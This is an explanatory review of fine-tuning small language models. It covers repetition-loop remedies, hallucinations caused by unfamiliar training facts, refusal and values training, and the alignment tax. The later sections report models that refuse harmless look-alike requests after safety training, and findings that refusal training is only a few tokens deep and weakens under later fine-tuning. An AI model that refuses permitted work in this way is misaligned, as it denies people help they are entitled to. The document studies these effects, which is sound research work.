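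Raising the temperature is the simplest remedy, but it reduces accuracy. Ivgi and colleagues sampled list answers from Pythia-12B at increasing temperatures. Repeats became less common, but made-up items became more common and the number of correct items fell. In their example, the first token of a correct item has a probability of 0.51, so greedy decoding always picks it but ordinary sampling misses it almost half the time.

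A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, without changing the temperature. The common version divides a token's score by a fixed number if the score is positive and multiplies it by that number if it is negative. With a penalty of 1.3, a score of 13 drops to 10, which makes the token about 20 times less likely relative to tokens that haven't appeared. A score of 3 drops to 2.3, which makes the token only about half as likely. Adding 10 to every score would turn the second case into the first without changing the model's original probabilities. The penalty's strength therefore depends on the overall level of a model's scores, which is arbitrary, and a setting that works for one model may be far too strong for another.

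The penalty also applies to words that the answer needs to repeat. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports that a penalty of at least 1.15 reduced repetition in several cases. At 1.30, however, the refusal "I cannot help with that" became "I cannot help with thus" because the model had already used the standard wording. The 1.30 penalty also introduced a nonexistent command into the model's code, which was unaffected at 1.15.

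Other penalties subtract a fixed amount from a token's score, as Hewitt and colleagues' hand-written rule against repetition does. This delays a lock but may not prevent it. With a nucleus threshold of 0.9, subtracting 1 makes the loop lock when the token's original probability reaches 0.961 instead of 0.9. Subtracting 3 raises that point to 0.9945. In Chen and Wang's experiment, the typical token's probability was above 0.9945 after 200 repetitions in every model.

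A penalty that keeps growing can overcome this. In DRY (short for "don't repeat yourself"), a widely used example, the penalty grows exponentially with the length of the passage that a token would repeat. To protect formatting, DRY restarts its count after every line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk, so loops made of short lines or JSON fields can escape it. When Chen and Wang put a colon after every six tokens, DRY left 61% of the loops locked, compared with 0.2% when they put one after every eight.

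They proposed a penalty that instead counts how often the same continuation has occurred, regardless of punctuation. The table shows how many of 1,800 structured outputs from five models, with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters, looped until they reached the length limit. The last column is from separate mathematics tests.

| Decoding | Loops reaching the limit | Effect on mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
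| Recommended settings | 319 | None (baseline) |
| With DRY | 150 | 2.5 to 14.2 points lower |
| With DRY and the count penalty | 0 | About the same as with DRY |
| With the count penalty alone | 1 | Close to the baseline |

DRY lowers accuracy because a derivation often has to repeat the same expressions. The count penalty alone avoids this loss, but it produced fewer new items than DRY when the models wrote long lists. Both also make the models worse at repeating text word for word when asked. With DRY, their success rate on this task fell from over 90% to about 10%.

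### Training on the model's own loops

SFT never has the model continue from its own mistakes, so it doesn't directly make loops less likely. Remedies that change the model therefore tend to show it repetitive text and penalize it for continuing the repetition. Hyperfitting is an exception, since it reduced repetition in some models using only ordinary text.

Welleck and colleagues add a second term to the loss, which they call unlikelihood. For each unwanted token *c*, it is

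$$-\log\bigl(1 - p(c \mid \text{preceding text})\bigr)$$

An unwanted token with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.30 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.1 adds only 0.11. The researchers had the model write continuations with greedy decoding and treated tokens in repeated sequences as unwanted. Training GPT-2 this way cut the share of repeated four-token sequences from 50.6% to 4.2% without making it worse at predicting text. In a similar test on their own model, 1,500 updates were enough for a large improvement.

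Xu and colleagues construct the loops themselves by repeating a sentence from the training data many times, then train the model to give each copy a lower probability than the last. If the target is half the previous value, a token with a probability of 0.4 in one copy should have 0.2 in the next and 0.1 in the one after. This also reduced repetition without making the model worse at predicting text. Neither experiment tested whether a chat model would give better answers.

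*LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, Liquid AI's announcement of a current 1.2-billion-parameter reasoning model, reports how often the model looped on a set of representative prompts after each stage of training.

| After this stage | Answers with loops (%) |
|---|---|
| Mid-training, which included reasoning examples | 15.74 |
| SFT | 14.98 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 4.32 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.36 |

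SFT barely changed how often the model looped. For preference training, the company generated six answers to each prompt, five by sampling and one by greedy decoding. An LLM judge picked the best as the preferred answer. If any of the six looped, a looping answer became the rejected one, whatever score the judge had given it. The company then added a penalty for repeated sequences early in reinforcement learning.

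The figures don't isolate the effect of these measures, since each stage also taught the model other things. Liquid AI doesn't report how many prompts it used, so the small drop after SFT could be chance, though the later drops are probably too large to be. The model had also gone through far more training than someone with a modest dataset could provide.

Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* describes Antidoom, a later method that retrains only the token that starts a loop. Antidoom has the model answer difficult prompts at a low temperature and looks for passages that repeat at least four times. It then finds the first token of the first repeat, where the model could still have written something else.

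That token is marked as rejected, and up to 20 plausible alternatives from the model's own predictions are marked as preferred. Using several alternatives keeps the training from replacing one overused word with another. The loss also keeps the scores of all other tokens close to their original values. The company typically trains with LoRA for one epoch on about 20,000 such examples.

The share of looping answers on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of a 2.6-billion-parameter model, and from 22.9% to 1% in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 with greedy decoding. Both models also scored higher on other tests. The training examples contain no new mathematics or code, so Liquid AI attributes the higher scores to the models finishing answers that they could already have worked out.

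The words that most often started a loop in the 2.6-billion-parameter model were "the", "So", "Alternatively", "Wait" and "But". These words are useful in normal reasoning, so the program limits how often each can appear as a rejected choice. Training for too long still made models worse and often created new loops. The company usually stopped training when the preferred tokens had overtaken the rejected one in only 35% of examples. A second round could then deal with loops that started at other words.

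At least for the 2.6-billion-parameter model in Antidoom, most of the benefit of a higher temperature came from avoiding loops. Before the training, the model scored better on tests as the temperature rose. Afterwards, it did best with nearly greedy decoding and got worse at temperature 1.

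## Teaching answers the model does not know

A small model that stops in the right place and avoids loops can still make fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Its training answers may be partly responsible. People or much larger models usually write them, and the answers include facts that the small model never stored during pre-training. Training on such a fact teaches the model to state something it has no basis for, and it may then do the same with other questions.

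In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) estimated how common unfamiliar facts are in ordinary chat data. They split the answers in OpenAssistant, a crowd-sourced collection of conversations, into single claims and tested whether the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model could recall each one. It failed on about a fifth of the claims that required knowledge. Choosing answers for their quality may make this worse. *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (2025) warns that expert-level answers may contain much that the model doesn't know.

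### What the loss rewards

Suppose a dataset asks for the capital of France and for the birthplace of a little-known engineer, with the answers "Paris" and "Leeds". (The numbers in this example are invented, and each answer counts as one token.)

The base model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.60, for a loss of 0.51. Most of the remaining probability is on other ways to begin the answer, such as "The capital". Raising the probability of "Paris" to 0.95 cuts the loss to 0.05. The model had already learned the fact, so the example mainly teaches it to answer directly.

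The model initially gives "Leeds" a probability of 0.002, for a loss of 6.21. It can lower this loss by memorizing where the engineer was born, which usually takes many passes over the data, or it can do so sooner by guessing. If "Leeds" is the answer to one in ten of the unfamiliar birthplace questions, the model can give it a probability of 0.10 for every unfamiliar person.

| What the model does | Probability of "Leeds" | Loss |
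|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| Guesses towns by how common they are | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Guesses half the time, otherwise answers "I don't know" | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Has memorized the fact | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The model can remove most of the loss by guessing a town, without learning anything about the engineer. Answering "I don't know" gives a higher loss than guessing, because the training answer is always a town.

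The answers to unfamiliar questions in the training data shape how a model answers new questions when it doesn't know the answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, call this a blind guess and tested for it with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They fine-tuned one copy on multiple-choice questions, with the answers to the unfamiliar ones split evenly between B and C. The less familiar the subject of a new question, the closer the model's predictions came to an even split between B and C. Another copy, trained with all four letters equally common, moved toward an even split among all four.

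### Sorting facts by what the model knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked whether learning new facts also damages old ones. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2, whose size Google has not published, and short factual questions such as which country a place is in. They put each question to the base model many times, with different example questions in the prompt, and sorted the facts into four groups:

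- Highly known: greedy decoding always gives the right answer.
- Maybe known: greedy decoding gives it with some prompts but not others.
- Weakly known: greedy decoding never gives it, but sampling sometimes does.
- Unknown: the model never gives it.

They then varied the share of unknown facts in the training data. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When half the facts were unknown, test accuracy peaked once the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones, then fell as it learned the rest.

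The damage was largest when all the training facts were unknown. The model trained only on unknown facts still answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions correctly at the best stopping point, but only 55.8% after long training. Stopping early prevented most of the harm because the model had not yet learned the unknown facts at that point.

### The same experiment at 1.5 billion parameters

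In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. They trained it on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on other facts it knew before training.

Accuracy on these test facts reached 93% within two epochs, as the model learned the question-and-answer format. It then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. A copy trained only on known facts finished at 96%, so the format and the extra training can't explain the loss. Accuracy fell more on facts the model had only partly known, from about 64% to 43%. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters lost 11 to 12 points on well-known facts, so the problem affects larger models too.

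Few people would build a chat dataset in which half the examples contain unknown facts. Kaplan and colleagues therefore also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 Alpaca examples for five epochs. The table shows the win rate against Alpaca's reference answers after four epochs and the accuracy on well-known facts after five.

| Training | Win rate (%) | Accuracy on known facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
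| None (base model) | 38.8 | 82.0 |
| Ordinary full fine-tuning | 50.5 | 79.5 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3 | 85.2 |
| Attention layers only | 47.2 | 86.0 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy rose to 86.9% after three epochs and then fell. The final score is 2.6 points below the base model's, or about six of the 229 test questions, which could be chance. The fall from the peak is about 17 questions, which is less likely to be chance. Alpaca seems to do much less damage than a dataset in which half the facts are unknown to the model, and most of that damage came after the third epoch. Anyone making many passes through a small dataset should therefore test the model on some facts it knew at the start.

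The last two rows show possible remedies. Self-distillation adds a penalty when the model's predictions move away from those of a saved copy. In this experiment, the copy was made after the first epoch. With 8,000 unknown facts, self-distillation cut the loss of known facts from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned 93% of the new ones. It requires running the saved copy alongside the model during training. Training only the attention layers kept the model from learning any new facts, which is fine if the goal is only to teach it to answer requests. But in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, this worked only when the researchers trained a single part of the attention layers.

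### A few unknown facts of one kind

How unknown facts are spread across the dataset may matter more than their total share. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on four types of real facts, with 500 examples of each. Replacing all the examples of one type with unknown facts lowered accuracy after three epochs by 37% on known test facts of that type, about 3% on the other three types, and 7% on unrelated questions.

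Keeping some examples of the same type whose answers the model already knew considerably reduced the damage from unknown examples. Without them, even a few unknown examples did serious harm. For instance, 40 questions about rare minerals the model didn't know could do more damage if the dataset had no questions about minerals it did know.

Early stopping gave less protection in a version of the experiment that used made-up people. The researchers first taught the model these people's birth years and universities. One epoch of training on unknown facts then cut its accuracy on facts of the same type by about half. Llama 3.2 1B lost about as much accuracy with the default three epochs.

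Changing the order of the examples helped more. The researchers trained the model on unknown facts first and on known facts, 20% of the data, last. The model was nearly as accurate as one trained only on known facts, and much more accurate than one trained on the same examples shuffled together. Accuracy also improved on types of fact missing from the known examples, so those examples did more than remind the model of particular answers. Nobody has shown that this ordering works for general chat data, but it is easy to try.

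### How one fact can disturb another

Kaplan and colleagues suggest that new facts interfere with old ones when the model represents their subjects similarly. They taught the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 that made-up places were in real countries. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The table shows the effect of 10,000 such facts on the model's knowledge of real places. Its similarity figures compare the base model's internal values for the made-up names with those for real cities.

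| Made-up names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| City-like, with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| City-like, with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The model learned all the new facts in every case. Teaching it a million facts led to a drop of 39 points with city-like names but only about 4 with random identifiers, so a lack of storage space can't be the main cause of the drop.

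The researchers explain this with a simplified model of memory. Suppose the network stores the subject of each fact as a vector *k* of length one and each possible answer as a vector *u*. One training step on a new subject *j* with answer *a* changes the score of any answer *y* for an old subject *h* by

$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta \; \bigl[u_y \cdot (u_a - \bar{u})\bigr] \; (k_j \cdot k_h)$$

where η is the learning rate and *ū* is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions. The last factor measures how similar the two subjects are. If it is 0.7 for Bergadena and Milan, then teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece pushes Milan toward Greece 70% as strongly. The model gets Milan wrong once many such pushes have raised "Greece" above "Italy". The formula predicts which names do more damage, but not how much.

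Dang and colleagues found a similar effect in the wording of questions. Training on unknown facts harmed answers to questions that used similar words much more than answers to questions that meant the same thing in different words. They also found that the model paid less attention to the person's name after this training, which may be why it relied on the rest of the question.

Interference and blind guessing probably cause different errors. Kaplan and colleagues tested facts that the model had known, and training on random identifiers did little harm to its recall of them. The experiment doesn't show how the model would answer questions about subjects it had never known, which is where Kang and colleagues found that models guess.

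### LoRA, full fine-tuning and borrowed phrases

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether general instruction data damages models. They trained Llama 2 models with 7 billion or more parameters on datasets of 1,000 to 326,000 examples, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning, and had GPT-4 grade answers to 800 requests. They report that the findings also held for the 1.3-billion-parameter Phi-1.5.

LoRA mainly changed the first 5% of the tokens in each sentence, and the new words were mostly openers such as "However" and other stylistic choices. Full fine-tuning changed words of all kinds throughout the answer. More data barely improved the LoRA models' scores, and a LoRA model trained on 1,000 examples scored higher on factuality and helpfulness than models fully fine-tuned on 52,000 or 326,000. A LoRA model trained on general examples even did better on medical questions than one fully fine-tuned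 on 52,000 medical examples.

Four experts marked false or unhelpful phrases in the models' answers and looked for their origin in the training data. They traced 87% of 1,000 such phrases from fully fine-tuned models to a training example about a related concept, compared with 13.9% of 500 phrases from LoRA models. One model, asked about the longest and shortest words in English, took parts of its answer from examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom.

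The experts matched phrases by reading, which doesn't prove that a training example caused an error. The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning is more convincing because the experts examined both in the same way. But Ghosh and colleagues used the same learning rate for both methods, so LoRA may have done less damage partly because it learned less.

Kaplan and colleagues' results support that explanation. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with LoRA until it had learned about 95% of the unknown facts, as many as with full fine-tuning. It then answered 81% to 83% of the known test questions correctly, compared with 78% after full fine-tuning. LoRA seems to protect a small model mainly until it has learned the unknown facts.

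Copying the style of a more knowledgeable source can also reduce accuracy. After full fine-tuning on LIMA, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 often began an answer with correct facts and then invented others to match the length of the training answers. When Ghosh and colleagues instead trained the model on LIMA answers that GPT-4 had shortened, its answers had less depth but were more factual and helpful. Shorter training answers may help smaller models even more, but this comparison tested only the 7-billion-parameter model.

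### Dropping or rewriting unfamiliar claims

Removing unknown examples is the most direct remedy. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, this prevented most of the later decline in accuracy without lowering the peak. But keeping only the facts a model knows best can reduce accuracy. Training on maybe-known facts gave a test accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for highly known ones. When Kaplan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on highly known facts alone, its accuracy on weakly known facts fell from about 16% to below 5%.

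A chat answer often mixes familiar and unfamiliar claims, so dropping the whole example also discards useful material. Becker and colleagues compared ways of changing only the answers. They trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on different versions of the same 3,468 OpenAssistant examples and asked each resulting model for biographies of 500 people. The table counts the claims that each person's Wikipedia page supported. The counts of unsupported claims are calculated from the published percentages and rounded.

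| Training answers | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,061 | 9,000 | 4 |
| Written by the base model | 5,066 | 9,800 | 6 |
| Written by the base model, then fact-checked | 3,663 | 5,000 | 6 |
| Original, without low-probability claims | 5,043 | 6,100 | 3 |
| Original, without claims the base model can't recall | 2,561 | 2,000 | 252 |

Having the base model write its own answers didn't help, because the model then trained on claims it had made up. Removing claims to which the base model gave a low probability cut unsupported claims by about a third and removed almost no supported ones. On this test, this filtering is the best choice for someone who wants an informative model.

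The last method was much stricter. A larger model wrote five questions about each claim, and the base model answered each question twice. The claim stayed only if at least two questions got a matching answer and no more than two got a contradicting one. The larger model then rewrote the answer without the claims that failed, or replaced it with a refusal if too little was left. This removed over three-quarters of the unsupported claims but also half of the supported ones, and the model refused to write half of the biographies. Most refusals concerned people the ordinary fine-tuned model had invented facts about. But in a separate test on a wider range of subjects, the model also refused to write about some well-known ones.

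### Training a model to say it doesn't know

Replacing the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" changes the model's blind guess. In the earlier example, the model can then reach a low loss on the question about the engineer without naming a town. Kang and colleagues tried this with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which answered "I don't know" more often as questions became less familiar. When they instead gave the same number of "I don't know" labels to randomly chosen questions, the model was as likely to use the phrase on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. The labels therefore have to match what the particular model knows, and refusals written for another model may not.

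Gekhman and colleagues measured the effect of replacing unknown answers with "I don't know" in a training set of half known and half unknown facts. When trained on the true answers, the model got 43.0% of test questions right at the best stopping point. When trained with the replacements, it answered only 58.7% of the questions but got 61.8% of those right. That is about 36% of all questions, so the model gave far fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones. Longer training didn't reduce its accuracy on the questions it answered.

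Training a model to say when it is unsure may help small models less. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) trained models to add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after each answer, depending on whether the base model had got the question right. They scored how well each model's confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones, with 100 as a perfect score. On general-knowledge questions from subjects in the training data, a 13-billion-parameter model scored 68.9, compared with 51.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 25.0, compared with 24.2. Each question had four options, so guessing would get about 25% right, and the small model may have known too few answers for its confidence to be useful.

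Small models may also lack a clear internal signal that an answer is right. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a distinct internal signal for refusing in three small models. Strengthening it made two of them begin every answer with a refusal. The researchers found no comparable signal for correctness in the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3. Their best candidate predicted right answers little better than question difficulty did, and changing it had no consistent effect. Teaching such a model to refuse may therefore be easier than teaching it which questions to refuse.

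Models trained to be cautious aren't always cautious on new prompts. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reviews earlier work in which caution transferred poorly between subjects and later fine-tuning weakened it. In a reinforcement-learning experiment in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. Without that instruction at test time, the model never correctly said "I don't know."

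Google includes examples of hedging and refusal in the training data for its Gemma 4 models, the smallest of which are meant for phones and laptops. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) says that this improved factuality without harming other measures, but gives no separate figures for the small models. Someone adding such examples to a small dataset can check for unnecessary refusals by counting how often the new model refuses questions that the base model answered correctly.

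## Teaching refusals, values and honesty

Developers also fine-tune models to change which requests they refuse, what values their answers express and how honest they are. The results are easy to misread, because a model that refuses a harmful request may only have learned to produce a phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" when certain words appear in the prompt. It may instead have learned a policy of responding to what the user is asking for, however they word it. A stable value would also guide the model in situations that the training examples didn't cover, and it would survive later training on something else.

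### Eighty texts about values

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) of OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on only 80 questions and answers. They first wrote positions on eight sensitive subjects. On human appearance, for example, the model should treat beauty as subjective and oppose unhealthy standards. A professional writer then answered the questions in 40 to 340 words each. Ten questions, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", targeted subjects on which the model had done badly. The other 70 covered broad topics like history, science and government policy.

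They trained eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, for two epochs. This took 40 updates in batches of four, or 20 for the smallest model, which used batches of eight. As a control, they trained other copies on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, to see whether good writing alone would have the same effect.

The test had 40 new questions, and each model answered every question three times at temperature 0.7. Raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the written positions, without knowing which model had written it. An automatic classifier estimated how toxic each answer was. The models trained on the 80 texts did better on both measures than the base models and the controls. The ratings rose with model size, and the largest model improved most. Its average rating went from 2.86 to 3.93 on questions about abuse and violence, and from 3.20 to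 4.56 on health.

The training texts contained nothing similar to 34 of the 40 test questions, so the models had learned more than a set of answers. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that the training brought out similar positions already present in GPT-3's pre-training data, an idea close to the later superficial alignment hypothesis. This could explain why the small models gained less, since they had learned less from that data.

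In a word-association test, the researchers had each model complete prompts about religious groups, 800 times per prompt, and looked for the top descriptive word. After training on the 80 texts, the top word for Muslims changed from "Brotherhood" to "Terrorism" in the 125-million-parameter model and from "Numberless" to "Isil" in the 760-million-parameter one. One top word is a noisy measure, but these results give no sign that the training removed such associations from small models.

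The researchers checked for lost abilities only at 175 billion parameters, where 12 of 18 test scores stayed within one percentage point and the rest within about two. How much ability the smaller models lost from the training, if any, is unknown.

### A few hundred refusals

Models don't learn to refuse harmful requests from general instruction data. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on Alpaca examples alone. Of the first 50 answers to malicious instructions that the researchers read, 44 were unsafe. They then added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 Alpaca examples. Most of the safety examples paired a harmful instruction with a refusal written by GPT-3.5-turbo.

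Harmfulness began to fall with only 100 safety examples. With 500 to 1,000 examples, or about 2% to 5% of the data, it fell substantially. The models did as well as before on standard tests, and their win rate against text-davinci-003 stayed between 30% and 35%.

Safety training made the model too cautious about harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 such prompts. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few harmless prompts of this kind for the model to learn the difference.

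They tested no model below 7 billion parameters and say they don't know whether a different size would need a different number of examples. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, come closest to an answer. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model and two larger models on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals, then decoded greedily. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models refused over 90% of toxic prompts, while the small one refused about 75%. Refusals of harmless prompts that resembled toxic ones exceeded 20%. The same training therefore taught the small model to refuse toxic prompts, but less reliably.

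During training, refusals of toxic prompts and of look-alikes rose together. In the small model, the probability of a refusal reached about 10% even for a request to describe how a hurricane forms. Lu and colleagues explain this with an approximate rule for the first token of an answer. If the model trains on refusing prompt *x*, its probability of refusing another prompt *x*′ changes by

$$\Delta P(\text{refusal} \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

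where *K* is large if the two prompts push the model's parameters in similar directions. "How to kill a python process" shares most of its words with a question about killing an animal, so a lesson in refusing one is partly a lesson in refusing the other. *K* between toxic prompts and look-alikes was high at the start and stayed high, which means that ordinary SFT did little to teach the model to separate them.

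Their remedy is an extra training stage before the safety training, which makes the model represent toxic prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them more differently. They report fewer unnecessary refusals on several benchmarks. One of these, XSTest, also supplied the 250 harmless prompts for the extra stage, so its score doesn't show how well the method works on new prompts.

Training a model to refuse harmful prompts on one subject can also make it refuse harmless prompts on others. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to refuse harmful political prompts, which raised its refusal rate on such prompts from 9% to 85%. Its rate of unsafe answers on a broader set of tests fell from 26% to 0.1%, but it also refused 74% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 2%.

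### What the first few words decide

A few hundred examples may be enough to teach a model to refuse because little has to change beyond the first few words of its answers. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then supplied the opening words of a refusal to base models with no safety training. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers.

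| Opening words supplied | Llama 2 base, 7 billion | Gemma base, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The base models already tended to continue a refusal once it had started, because refusals on the web rarely turn into help halfway through. Safety training can therefore look successful even if it only makes the opening words of a refusal more likely. Qi and colleagues found that the token probabilities of chat and base models differed most at the first few tokens of an answer, as Lin and colleagues had found for ordinary requests.

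The SFT loss favours this shortcut. Suppose a base model gives the five words of "I cannot help with that" probabilities of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7 (invented figures). The losses are 4.61, 3.00, 0.69, 0.11 and 0.36, so the first two words account for 87% of the total. If 500 safety examples begin this way, the dataset repeats those two words 500 times, while each explanation appears only once.

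This suggests that a model trained on a small dataset should quickly learn to refuse, as it did in Bianchi and colleagues' experiments. It should also refuse too often, because it can easily learn to attach a few opening words to the wrong cue. Later training on unrelated data may weaken the refusals by changing how answers begin. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless datasets made models less safe, so anyone adapting a chat model to a new task should retest its refusals.

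A very small model may learn the opening words of a refusal and still not complete it sensibly. Qi and colleagues tested only 7-billion-parameter models, which continue a refusal sensibly. Yuankai Li's GPT-2 small learned tactful openings from harmlessness data, but the rest of its answers were often poor.

Qi and colleagues extended the effect of safety training beyond the opening of an answer by adding examples that start with unsafe text and then turn into a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) also extended it, using preference training in stages. On the paper's measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe text, staged training averaged 9.0 between the 20th and 100th tokens, compared with 3.3 for ordinary preference training.

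### Refusing without the stock sentence

If the stock opening causes unnecessary refusals, removing it from the training data should reduce them. Kim and Kim (2026) tested this in *Refuse without Refusal* with 256 safety examples and 1,024 Alpaca examples. They rewrote the safety answers in several ways and trained a separate copy of each base model on each version. The table shows the percentage of requests that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered. The harmful requests come from the MaliciousInstruct test and the harmless ones from XSTest.

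| Safety answers in the training data | Harmful requests answered | Harmless look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then a reason | 2 | 39 |
| Stock refusal only | 2 | 48 |
| Reason, then stock refusal | 4 | 60 |
| Reason only | 6 | 71 |
| Reason that names the request | 5 | 80 |

After training on the usual format, which includes a stock refusal sentence, the model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. When trained on reasons alone, it explained how to blow up a balloon but warned that blowing up a house was illegal and dangerous. The stock sentence is the same for every harmful prompt, so the model can learn it without processing much of the request, whereas predicting a reason such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal" requires using what the prompt asks for.

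The drawback was that the model answered slightly more of the harmful requests. On AdvBench, a second set of harmful prompts, the difference was at most two points. The main experiments used base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, though Kim and Kim report the same trend at other sizes. Rewriting 256 answers takes little work, but a small model may find it harder to give a sensible reason than to repeat a stock sentence, so both versions are worth testing.

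### What alignment training costs a small model

Training a model to behave better may make it less capable, a loss known as the alignment tax. Two Anthropic studies, each using models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, found that this loss depended on model size.

The earlier study, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), used a prompt instead of fine-tuning on example answers. The 4,600-word prompt, placed before each test, contained 14 conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. On two sets of Python programming tasks, the smaller models did worse with the prompt, while the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did better. The researchers think the prompt confused the small models. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every model size.

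They also trained the prompt's effect into the models, a method they call context distillation. The model learns to predict text without the prompt *C* as the original model would with it, by minimizing

$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\bigl(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\bigr)$$

Here *p*₀ is the original model, *p*_θ is the one in training, *X* is ordinary text and *D*_KL measures how far apart their predictions are. This worked better than fine-tuning on the 14 conversations themselves, which are so few that the model would easily overfit.

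Four months later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, changed the models' parameters using people's choices between pairs of answers. This training lowered small models' average scores on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning, but raised those of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models. When the test prompt included worked examples, the large models scored about the same as before this training. Results on programming tests were similar.

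Small models also had more trouble with competing goals. Bai and colleagues trained preference models, which score answers, on helpfulness and harmlessness together. Giving harmlessness ten times as much weight cut accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% in the largest.

Two details may exaggerate the difference between small and large models. The researchers collected the feedback using 52-billion-parameter models, so the training answers were more like what the large models would write. The multiple-choice format also tended to lower the scores of small models and raise those of large ones.

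The alignment tax also depends on the amount of training. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that the tax grew as reinforcement learning raised the reward. A short SFT run on a modest dataset may therefore lower scores much less than Bai and colleagues' training did. The 275-million-parameter TinyLM kept nearly all its scores through a long SFT run, though that run used general chat data, not refusals.

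### Model size or training recipe

A recent study suggests that size isn't the only thing that matters. In *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026), the data are public test scores for 63 base models from 16 families. For each step up in size within a family, Amin calculates

$$\gamma = \frac{\Delta\,\text{TruthfulQA}}{\Delta\,\text{HellaSwag}}$$

HellaSwag tests whether a model can continue a text sensibly, and Amin uses it to measure reasoning. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods. HellaSwag scores rose by 13.9 points from OLMo-1B to OLMo-7B, while TruthfulQA scores stayed at 31.1%, so γ is zero. A negative γ means that the larger model reasoned better but was less truthful.

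In most families, γ was negative among small models and positive among large ones. Amin estimates that the sign changed at about 3.5 billion parameters in the Pythia models, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 13.4 billion. In other families, the change ranged from 0.12 billion (OPT) to 7 billion (Falcon).

This looks like Anthropic's pattern, and Amin calls the negative range an alignment tax. But none of these models had been through alignment training, so the scores show how two abilities change as base models grow, not how much ability alignment training takes away. Askell and colleagues also point out that TruthfulQA's developers designed it so that larger models would do worse. Amin found negative values only in comparisons that involved TruthfulQA, while reasoning, common sense and knowledge nearly always improved together. The effect may therefore come more from that test than from a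 general conflict between ability and good conduct.

The evidence for a sharp change is also weaker than it seems. Amin reports a correlation of −0.989 between the two scores across all eight Pythia models, which go up to 12 billion parameters. The correlation could hardly be so close to −1 if truthfulness had recovered much in the models above 3.5 billion parameters.
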